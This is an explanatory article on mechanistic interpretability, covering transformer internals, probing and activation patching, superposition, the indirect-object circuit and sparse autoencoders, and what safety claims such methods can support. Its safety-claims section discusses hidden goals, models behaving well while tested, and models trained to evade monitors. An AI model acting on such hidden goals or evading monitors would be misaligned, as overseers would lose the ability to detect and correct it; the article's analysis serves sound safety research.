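# Paradigms in mechanistic interpretability and whether the field can support safety claims

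## Basic ideas: networks, mechanisms, paradigms and safety claims

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants come from training on data rather than from a programmer, so even the builders who know how it was trained mostly don't know what it learned. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the field as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The word "mechanistic" comes from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. For example, a biologist can explain a heartbeat mechanistically by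 describing the valves, the muscle and the order in which they act.

Much of the work has a practical motive. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode, and gives AI safety as a main reason for wanting one. Researchers disagree about whether the field has the shared foundations of a mature science and whether its findings can support a claim that an AI system is safe.

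### Inside a language model

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent language model continues with "Rome". The model is a transformer, the kind of network behind most current chat assistants.

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a widely used model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each token gets a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers updates these vectors one after another. After the last layer, an "unembedding" step converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities. For a longer answer, the program appends the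 chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

The weights are the numbers that determine how each step transforms its input. Training sets them, and they are the same for every prompt. The activations are the numbers the network computes for one prompt. Replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" changes the activations from that word onwards but leaves the weights the same.

A layer has two components. One is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel, and it is the only place where information moves between positions. The example needs it: the last token is "in", which carries no information about any building, so something has to bring over what the model computed at "Colosseum". For position i, a head computes

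output_i = W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where x_j is the vector at position j. The matrix W_V selects what the head reads there, A_ij is the share of attention that position i gives to position j (the shares sum to one, and later positions get none), and W_O determines how the head writes the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that where a head looks and what it moves are separate matters, which researchers can study one at a time. The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position by itself. Its units are the neurons.

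Neither component replaces the vector it reads. Each adds its output to it:

h_after = h_before + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running sum to which each attention head and MLP adds its output. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless some layer removes it. Since the final vector is a sum (leaving out a rescaling step), a researcher can work out how much each head or MLP directly added to the score for "Rome". The stream has no preferred axes, so rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would give a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions rather than single coordinates. MLP neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately,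 which made the single neuron a natural first candidate for the unit of meaning. Problems with that candidate led to the idea of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons.

White-box methods use a model's weights or activations. Black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, as in benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Black-box tests are easy to run, cover a wide range of behaviour, and work on systems whose internals only the developer can see. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two models can give the same answers through quite different computations, one of which may fail on inputs the test didn't include.

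### Information that is present, used or explained

If a researcher suspects that the vector at "in", halfway through the model's layers, encodes the fact that the landmark is Italian, the easiest check is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from many prompts. The probe typically computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is a learned direction, b is a constant and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the probe correctly classifies landmarks absent from its training data, the information is present in the sense that a simple formula can extract it.

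A probe can decode information from a model's activations that the model doesn't use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusal from one layer's activations, then refusal is decodable there, but that doesn't show that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might represent some other property that affects both those activations and the refusal.

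To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change something. Ablation overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. If "Rome" disappears, the component mattered, but perhaps only because it registered that the text is in English. Activation patching is more selective:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with the saved one.
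3. Measure how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", usually by the difference between the two logits.
4. Repeat for other layers, positions and components.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the patch isolates the computation that depends on which landmark is named. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model handles language.

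The direction of a patch also matters, because putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is necessary for "Rome", while putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to restore "Rome". If the output needs both of two components, breaking either one damages it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough, breaking one has no effect, because the other still produces the output. An experimenter who patches single components in only one direction can therefore miss part of a mechanism. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out mathematically, for idealised cases, which interactions between components patching one site at a time cannot detect.

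Steering is another intervention, in which the experimenter adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the activations h, giving h + αv, and observes the model's behaviour. A common choice of v is the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that do not. Steering can be used to test whether a direction has an effect, or simply to control the model. Successful control is weak evidence about mechanism, because adding a large multiple of a direction may, for example, produce refusals through a process the model never uses without steering.

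A circuit is a part of the network's graph of computations. The nodes of this graph are heads, MLPs, neurons or features, and the edges are the flows of information between them. To take an invented example, a circuit for the Colosseum prompt might consist of certain MLPs that retrieve the landmark's location at the last token of "Colosseum", a head that carries it to "in", and later layers that turn it into the score for "Rome". Real proposals are messier. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with activations from a different prompt and check whether the behaviour persists, then disable the circuit and check whether the behaviour fails. They can also patch a single edge to learn whether one part affects another directly or through a third.

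A circuit that passes both tests may still not explain the whole computation. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompts tested, and that a successful circuit need not be the smallest one. Joshi and colleagues add that it need not be the only one. Their general rule is that evidence from one rung of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions does not justify claims on a higher rung. The ladder rises from association (does A go with B?) through intervention (does changing A change B?) to counterfactuals (in this very case, would changing A have changed B?). Faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the computation the model performs, is thus a matter of degree and depends on which tests the researchers ran.

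### Kuhn's phases and Lakatos's test

The terms used to debate the field's maturity come from two philosophers of science. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that science in its normal periods depends on a paradigm. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* summarises his view, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles and the tools to solve them. It centres on a concrete achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that later scientists use as a model.

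Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools disagree about its basic entities and methods, and each author starts again from the foundations. Kuhn's examples include the study of electricity before Benjamin Franklin, when there were almost as many theories as leading experimenters. Researchers in such a field can make real discoveries, but they have trouble building on them.

Once a field accepts a paradigm, normal science begins. Researchers take the foundations for granted and work on detailed puzzles, and when they fail to solve one, the researcher is blamed rather than the theory. For sixty years, calculations from Newton's theory gave only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point of its orbit closest to the earth. Few took this as a reason to change the law of gravitation, and in 1750 the mathematician Clairaut traced the error to the calculations. An anomaly like this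 becomes a crisis when it goes unsolved for long enough, or when it concerns something fundamental or practically urgent. Researchers then propose more and more versions of the paradigm, until they no longer agree on what it is. The crisis may end when they solve the problem with the old methods, shelve it, or shift to a new paradigm. On Kuhn's account, scientists do not abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it, so accumulated failures alone do not amount to a paradigm shift.

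Imre Lakatos offered a test of whether a line of research is going well. He judged research programmes, each of which is a series of theories that share a "hard core" of claims. Scientists in the programme protect this core from refutation by revising a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions when a prediction fails. In his 1968–69 paper, *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos limited this protection by distinguishing between progressive and degenerating changes. A series of theories is progressive if each new theory predicts facts that its predecessor did not, and if some of those predictions come true. It degenerates if the revisions only explain failures away.

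The return of Halley's comet is the standard example of a successful prediction. Halley used Newton's theory to calculate the orbit of the comet seen in 1682 and correctly predicted that it would return in 1758. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* stresses that the prediction must be surprising, meaning that neither rival programmes nor common opinion would have made it. Lakatos also allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so the result of his test holds only for the date on which it is applied.

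In interpretability, a hard core might be the belief that networks compute with features that people can identify. The protective belt would hold more specific assumptions, for example that each feature is a linear direction, or that a particular training method recovers it. When a method fails, researchers can blame the method and keep the core. By Lakatos's standard, this is legitimate if the replacement leads to correct new predictions about how networks behave, and suspect if it only accommodates the failure. The two philosophers' questions can have different answers, because a programme can degenerate while its community agrees on methods, or progress in a field without consensus.

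### Five safety claims, from weaker to stronger

The most modest safety claim is that something inside the model caused a particular behaviour in a particular case, for example that a certain direction made the model refuse a certain request. To support it, an investigator reruns the same prompt with one internal change and shows that the behaviour changes. The investigator also needs to compare this with random changes of the same size, since a large enough change can disrupt almost any behaviour. Joshi and colleagues would accept such a result for that run, but would ask for a model of the underlying causal structure before anyone extended it to other inputs.

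The claim "this monitor catches most cases" covers many inputs, but supporting it doesn't require a causal explanation. A probe that only correlates with deception could make a good alarm. The claim does require a test on labelled cases that weren't used to build the monitor and that resemble real use, with both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate reported. When dangerous cases are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations it will catch 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The test results are also weak evidence of how well the monitor will work against new kinds of attack, or on a model whose training has taught it to evade the monitor.

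A report that "no hidden goal was found" can be true even if the model has one, so its value depends on how likely the search was to find it. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If the search would find such a goal 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%. The auditor therefore needs to measure the detection rate. The obvious way is to plant goals in test models and search for them, but this does not show whether goals that arise on their own are equally easy to find.

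"There is no hidden goal" is an absence claim about the model itself. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent, and they list verifying absence among the tasks for which mechanistic methods are most needed. A goal that becomes active only under some rare condition will not show up in tests that lack that condition, and a model that recognises a test may behave well while the test lasts. A mechanistic explanation can also miss a goal if it does not account for the part of the computation that contains it. The claim would therefore need either a nearly complete and faithful account of the model, or a search with a detection rate close to 100% for every form a hidden goal could take.

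The most demanding claim is that the chance of failure is below a stated bound. Supporting it requires a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and an argument that yields the bound. If n independent trials produce no failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, so establishing a bound of one in a million by testing alone takes about three million trials without a failure. Those trials must also be drawn from the conditions the model will face in use, which they are not if users search for inputs that break the model or if the model acts differently under test. Knowledge of the mechanism could in principle replace some of the trials by showing that the same computation governs untested cases. That knowledge would have to cover ordinary errors as well as hidden goals, since a model with no hidden goal can still fail through incompetence.

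## From neurons to superposition, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network for classifying images, won the annual ImageNet contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Its success showed little about what it had learned. Some deep-learning researchers doubted that such networks contained any interesting structure, according to the blog post *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, so for most of the next decade just finding and documenting some was a contribution to the field.

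### Pictures of what neurons respond to

AlexNet is a convolutional network, so each of its neurons applies one small pattern of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image to produce a map of where the neuron responds. Filters in the first layer act directly on pixels, so researchers can display them as small images. Deeper filters act on the outputs of other filters, and displaying them reveals almost nothing.

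In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) ran a network backwards to produce a picture of the parts of a photograph that had caused a given activation. They fed in the photograph, picked one activation and set all the others in that layer to zero. Then they reversed the layer's operations. Where the network had kept only the largest value in a small region, they put that value back in its recorded position. They set negative values to zero and applied the filters in transposed form. They repeated these steps for each earlier layer until they reached the pixels.

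The second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. Some results were hard to guess from the photographs alone. For example, one fifth-layer neuron responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

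Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across their test images and recorded how the output changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the network's classification to "tennis ball". When the square covered the structure that a visualisation had picked out, the corresponding neuron's activity fell, which is some evidence that the visualisations were accurate. The visualisations also exposed flaws in AlexNet's first two layers, and a version with smaller, more closely spaced filters classified images better.

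A month later, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed how much a small change in each pixel would change the score for a class. They showed that this method was closely related to the backwards projection.

Another approach is to generate an image instead of using photographs. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a chosen neuron fire more strongly. *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains that everything in the final image is there because it excites the neuron, whereas a photograph also contains things that merely tend to accompany the cause. Without constraints, however, the procedure produces noisy patterns that excite the neuron but look like nothing recognizable. Researchers therefore add constraints that favour natural-looking images, but stronger constraints make it harder to know whether a picture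 reflects the network or the constraint. A single image can also mislead. One neuron seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, but a more varied set of images suggested that it mostly responded to fur texture, and it also fired for a spoon of similar colour and texture.

### The three claims of the Circuits essay

By 2020 a group at OpenAI had spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, drew three general claims from this work:

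1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning combinations of neurons in a layer, and often to single neurons.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

They labelled the claims "speculative" and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

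The evidence for the first claim was strongest for curve detectors, a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. Images optimised to excite these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. The neurons also responded as expected to artificial curves, and when the researchers rotated an image, one detector became inactive as the next became active. The researchers could read a method for detecting curves from the incoming weights, and the later neurons that used the detectors' output responded to shapes like circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights by hand, based on their understanding of the method, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals, which was unlikely to happen by accident. The essay acknowledged that these tests did not rule out the neurons also responding to some other, rare stimulus. *The Missing Curve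 Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found more curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons.

The essay showed that the weights in a circuit could be interpreted. A curve detector receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. A larger circuit, spanning four layers, detects dogs' heads. Separate pathways detect heads facing left and right, each inhibiting the other, and later neurons combine these pathways to respond to heads facing either way.

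Universality had much less evidence behind it. A couple of simple features, including curve detectors, had appeared in several vision networks, and Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal". Olah made a stronger claim in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, saying that different networks learn the same features, the same circuits and "literally" the same weights. A few low-level visual features cannot establish that about networks in general. Olah and colleagues accepted in the essay that circuits research could survive without universality, but researchers would then have to study each important model more or less from scratch.

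The essay also compared interpretability to Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic fields, which have no agreement on what to study or how to judge results. It proposed treating networks as objects of natural science and making claims small enough to refute. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests it isn't detecting some subtle visual property they share. *Feature Visualization* had already concluded from such cases that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. Neuroscientists had known of similar cells in brains for years and called the property "mixed selectivity".

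Polysemantic neurons make circuits especially hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships, and a researcher cannot tell which of them matter.

Olah and colleagues proposed an explanation based on one circuit. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The group called this superposition and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons, since later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. Cammarata, one of Olah's coauthors, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the two of them had misread this circuit and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

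Superposition is geometrically possible. A space with n dimensions can have only n mutually perpendicular directions, but if the angles need only be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions can grow exponentially with n.

### How a small network stores extra features

To find out whether training would ever produce such an arrangement, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on invented data. Because they made up the features themselves, they could check exactly what each network did with them. An input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover the original:

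h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i in the smaller space. Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of these directions. The vector b is a set of learned constants, called biases, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the error

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

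Without the ReLU, the network gives the m most important features a dimension each and ignores the others. The reason is visible in a simplified form of the error for this linear case:

L ~ Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second sum penalizes interference, which arises whenever two directions overlap, positively or negatively. In a linear network, this penalty always cancels the gain from fitting in an extra feature.

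With the ReLU, when one feature is fully active and the rest are inactive, each term in the second sum becomes I_j · ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)². This is zero if the overlap is negative enough that W_j · W_i + b_j ≤ 0. Such negative overlaps cause error only when several features are active together, which is rare when features are sparse.

In the simplest case, a network has one dimension for two features. It can drop one feature or store the two in opposite directions, W = [1, −1], so that a positive number stands for the first and a negative number for the second. If both are fully active, they cancel and the network loses both. Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features and found a sharp boundary between these solutions, which they compared to a phase change in physics.

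### Five features in two dimensions

When five equally important features share two dimensions and each is active 5% of the time, the best solution is for their directions to point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, with a cosine similarity of about −0.81.

Suppose that every direction has length one, that there is no bias and that an active feature has the value 1. Numbering the features around the pentagon, the network's output after the ReLU is:

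| Features active in the input | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU removes both overlaps of −0.81 but leaves false readings of 0.31 at feature 1's neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would remove those too, but it would also lower every true reading by 0.31. The trained networks had a slightly negative bias, and their vectors were a little longer than one to compensate.

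The last row is a real failure because features 1 and 3 nearly cancel, and the largest output belongs to feature 2, which isn't in the input.

How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. If they are independent and each is active 5% of the time, an active feature overlaps with at least one of the other four 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of the time. Across all inputs, including the many with no active features, two or more are active together only about 2% of the time. A network that reserved its two dimensions for two features would read both perfectly but miss the other three, at least one of which is active in about 14% of inputs, so the pentagon is the better choice. If each feature were active half the time, an active feature would overlap with at least one other 94% of the time, and the pentagon would be a very poor choice.

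The arrangement is also sensitive to small differences between features. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched from the pentagon to two pairs of opposite directions, and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

Larger toy networks produced similar shapes. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, each set keeping largely out of the way of the rest. One can calculate the share of a dimension that a feature receives as

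D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one and the sum includes the feature itself. For the pentagon this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, as it should for five features sharing two dimensions. The group thought that the geometry might be partly a quirk of the toy model.

They also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature, since networks compute with features as well as store them. Doing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. Given 100 features and only 40 neurons, the networks dedicated each neuron to one feature when features were common. As features became rarer, some neurons handled several, and eventually all of them did. The networks could therefore do some useful computation on superposed features, though later theory found limits. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports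 a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for a broad class of tasks, computing k outputs in superposition takes at least on the order of √(k log k) neurons and k log k parameters, whereas only representing features takes far fewer neurons.

### From toy networks to real ones

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each replicated core results before publication, so there was little doubt about the findings in toy networks. But Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks, for which they had only indirect evidence. For example, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers of InceptionV1, which the toy model predicts if high-level features, such as a floppy ear, are rarer than simple edges.

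Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network may store its features at right angles to one another, in directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, two features stored diagonally across two neurons would make both neurons polysemantic. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes superposition as the widely accepted explanation for polysemanticity, but also cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that it can arise incidentally from regularisation or noise during training. The toy models show that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, but not that it produced those in any particular network.

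It was also unclear what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, which seemed too broad, or as any property that humans understand, which would exclude concepts that a network discovers before people do. They leaned towards defining it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular. Researchers also cannot tell whether a property meets it by examining only the network they are studying.

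"Toy Models of Superposition" was motivated largely by the goal of showing that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive someone. The paper's approach would be to list every feature in the model and then show that certain kinds of circuit do not exist. If each neuron had one meaning, listing the neurons would be enough, but under superposition features do not match up with individual neurons. Superposition also makes simpler checks less reliable, such as comparing a model's activations with those from known examples of deception, because unrelated features can have overlapping directions.

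The paper suggested training models without superposition, recovering the hidden directions from an ordinary trained model, or combining the two. Training without superposition would probably make models worse for a given number of neurons, since superposition lets a small network do some of what a larger one can. Most researchers instead tried to recover the directions, using sparse autoencoders. It was clear from the start that nobody knew how many features to look for, and that an incomplete list of features could not show that a model lacks a particular one.

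### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers could also study language models through their attention heads, which did not require solving superposition first. Two months after the toy models, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In a typical test, the model read that Mary and John had gone to a shop and then had to complete the sentence "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One simple way to get it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other.

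The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

They traced the circuit backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching. For each sentence they made a second version with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then patched in one head's output from the second version while holding the other heads fixed, so that the change could not reach its target through another head. They found 26 heads in seven classes:

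| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Detect that "John" has already occurred |
| Induction | 4 | Detect the same repetition by a different route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
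| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The S-inhibition heads carry one signal for the identity of the repeated name and another for the position where it first occurred. The researchers patched in sentences that altered one signal at a time and found that position had more than twice the effect of identity.

Surprisingly, disabling all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

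"Interpretability in the Wild" judged the circuit by three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. To test faithfulness, it replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. The circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference. For minimality, it showed that each head in the circuit contributed at least 1% of the original difference in some setting.

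Completeness was the hardest criterion to meet. If the circuit contains everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should have similar effects. The effects were similar when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's logit difference up to 3.09 away from the model's, a gap equal to 87% of the original logit difference. The full model evidently had ways of doing the task that the circuit did not include.

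The faithfulness figure looks less impressive when compared with that of a cruder circuit about half the size. The smaller circuit left out the backup and negative heads, yet its performance was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the gap for the 26-head circuit was 0.46.

The circuit did yield a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repetition, then repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John did not increase errors. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

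The analysis left much of the computation unexplained. It did not cover the MLPs, although disabling all of them after the first layer made the model fail the task, and it did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The method also preserved whatever all the sentences had in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, so the circuit describes how the model chooses between two names but not how it comes to predict a name at all. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some output heads did not attend to either name, which gives some reason to doubt the strong form of universality.

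The task has remained a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study why GPT-2 small fails on some prompts, reporting about 80% accuracy by its own measure. But the task is now so well known that it causes a problem for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that reports the right circuit may be remembering the original paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5, when simply asked about the circuit, could describe its main classes of heads and how they work together, though it credited the discovery to the wrong laboratory.

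## Sparse autoencoders as the common method, 2022 to 2025

Soon after the toy-model results of 2022, several groups began trying to recover the hidden directions, and by 2024 many of them were using sparse autoencoders. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) still hoped to check safety claims against a complete list of features, though he called the idea vague and highly speculative. Superposition was also an obstacle to more modest projects, such as using AI systems to interpret models.

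One option was to train models without superposition, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried and abandoned in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons still had several meanings. To explain why, they considered a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each determine a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the neuron with two meanings because its loss is lower.

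The alternative was dictionary learning, which treats each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list and estimates that list from the data. Barez and colleagues trace this approach to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak form of it, the sparse autoencoder, because it could handle billions of examples and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features the model itself cannot access. A sparse autoencoder does much the same arithmetic as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at separating superposed features.

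### The algorithm

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, trained on activations saved from the model under study. The hidden units are its latents, and there are usually many more of them than there are numbers in an activation vector x. The encoder computes how active each latent is:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

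The vector b_d is a learned baseline, which the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The encoder compares what remains with each row of W_e. The biases b_e set how strong a match has to be, and the ReLU switches off the latents that fall short. Each column of W_d is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

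The first term is the squared reconstruction error. With this term alone, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could reconstruct x perfectly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless. The second term, an L1 penalty, adds λ times the total latent activity to the loss, so training tends to favor explanations of x with only a few active latents. The columns of W_d need a fixed length, usually one. Otherwise training could halve every f and double every column, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

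The toy model's pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, makes a small example. Suppose that the autoencoder has already learned the five correct directions, that b_d is zero and that λ is 0.2. Feature 1 points along the first axis and is fully active, so x = (1, 0). The loss for four possible explanations is:

| Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
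| None | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 5, at 1.62 each | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 1, at 1.00 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1, at 0.90 | (0.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Latents 2 and 5 lie on either side of latent 1, so together they can reproduce x exactly, and only the penalty rules them out. An encoder can find the best answer in one step if each row of W_e is 1.30 times the matching direction and each bias is −0.40. Latent 1 then gets 1.30 × 1 − 0.40 = 0.90. Its neighbours get 1.30 × 0.31 − 0.40, which is about zero. The other two get negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero.

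The penalty lowers the best value from the true value of 1 to 0.90. For a single latent with true strength a, training minimises (a − f)² + λf, and setting the derivative to zero gives f = a − λ/2. This effect, which researchers call shrinkage, makes every active latent too weak and sets any latent with a true strength below λ/2 to zero.

Later variants separate the choice of latents from the estimate of their strength. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, but it allows the same number of latents for a simple token as for a complicated one. In the gated version, by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, one part of the encoder selects which latents are on and another estimates how strong they are, and the penalty applies only to the first part. JumpReLU passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs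 zero. If the threshold is 0.5 and the encoder rows are the feature directions, JumpReLU turns the pentagon's five values of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 into the correct values of 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

None of these variants solves a harder problem, which is that the sparsest explanation can identify the wrong features. When features 1 and 3 are both fully active, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 2. The true explanation incurs a penalty of 0.40, while latent 2 alone also gives a perfect reconstruction and incurs a penalty of only 0.12, even though feature 2 is inactive. A TopK autoencoder with k = 1 also selects latent 2. Exact coincidences like this should be much rarer in thousands of dimensions, but the loss has no term that would detect one.

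### A model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors. Anthropic's papers call latents "features", which makes it easy to forget that the match between latents and the model's own features is a hypothesis.

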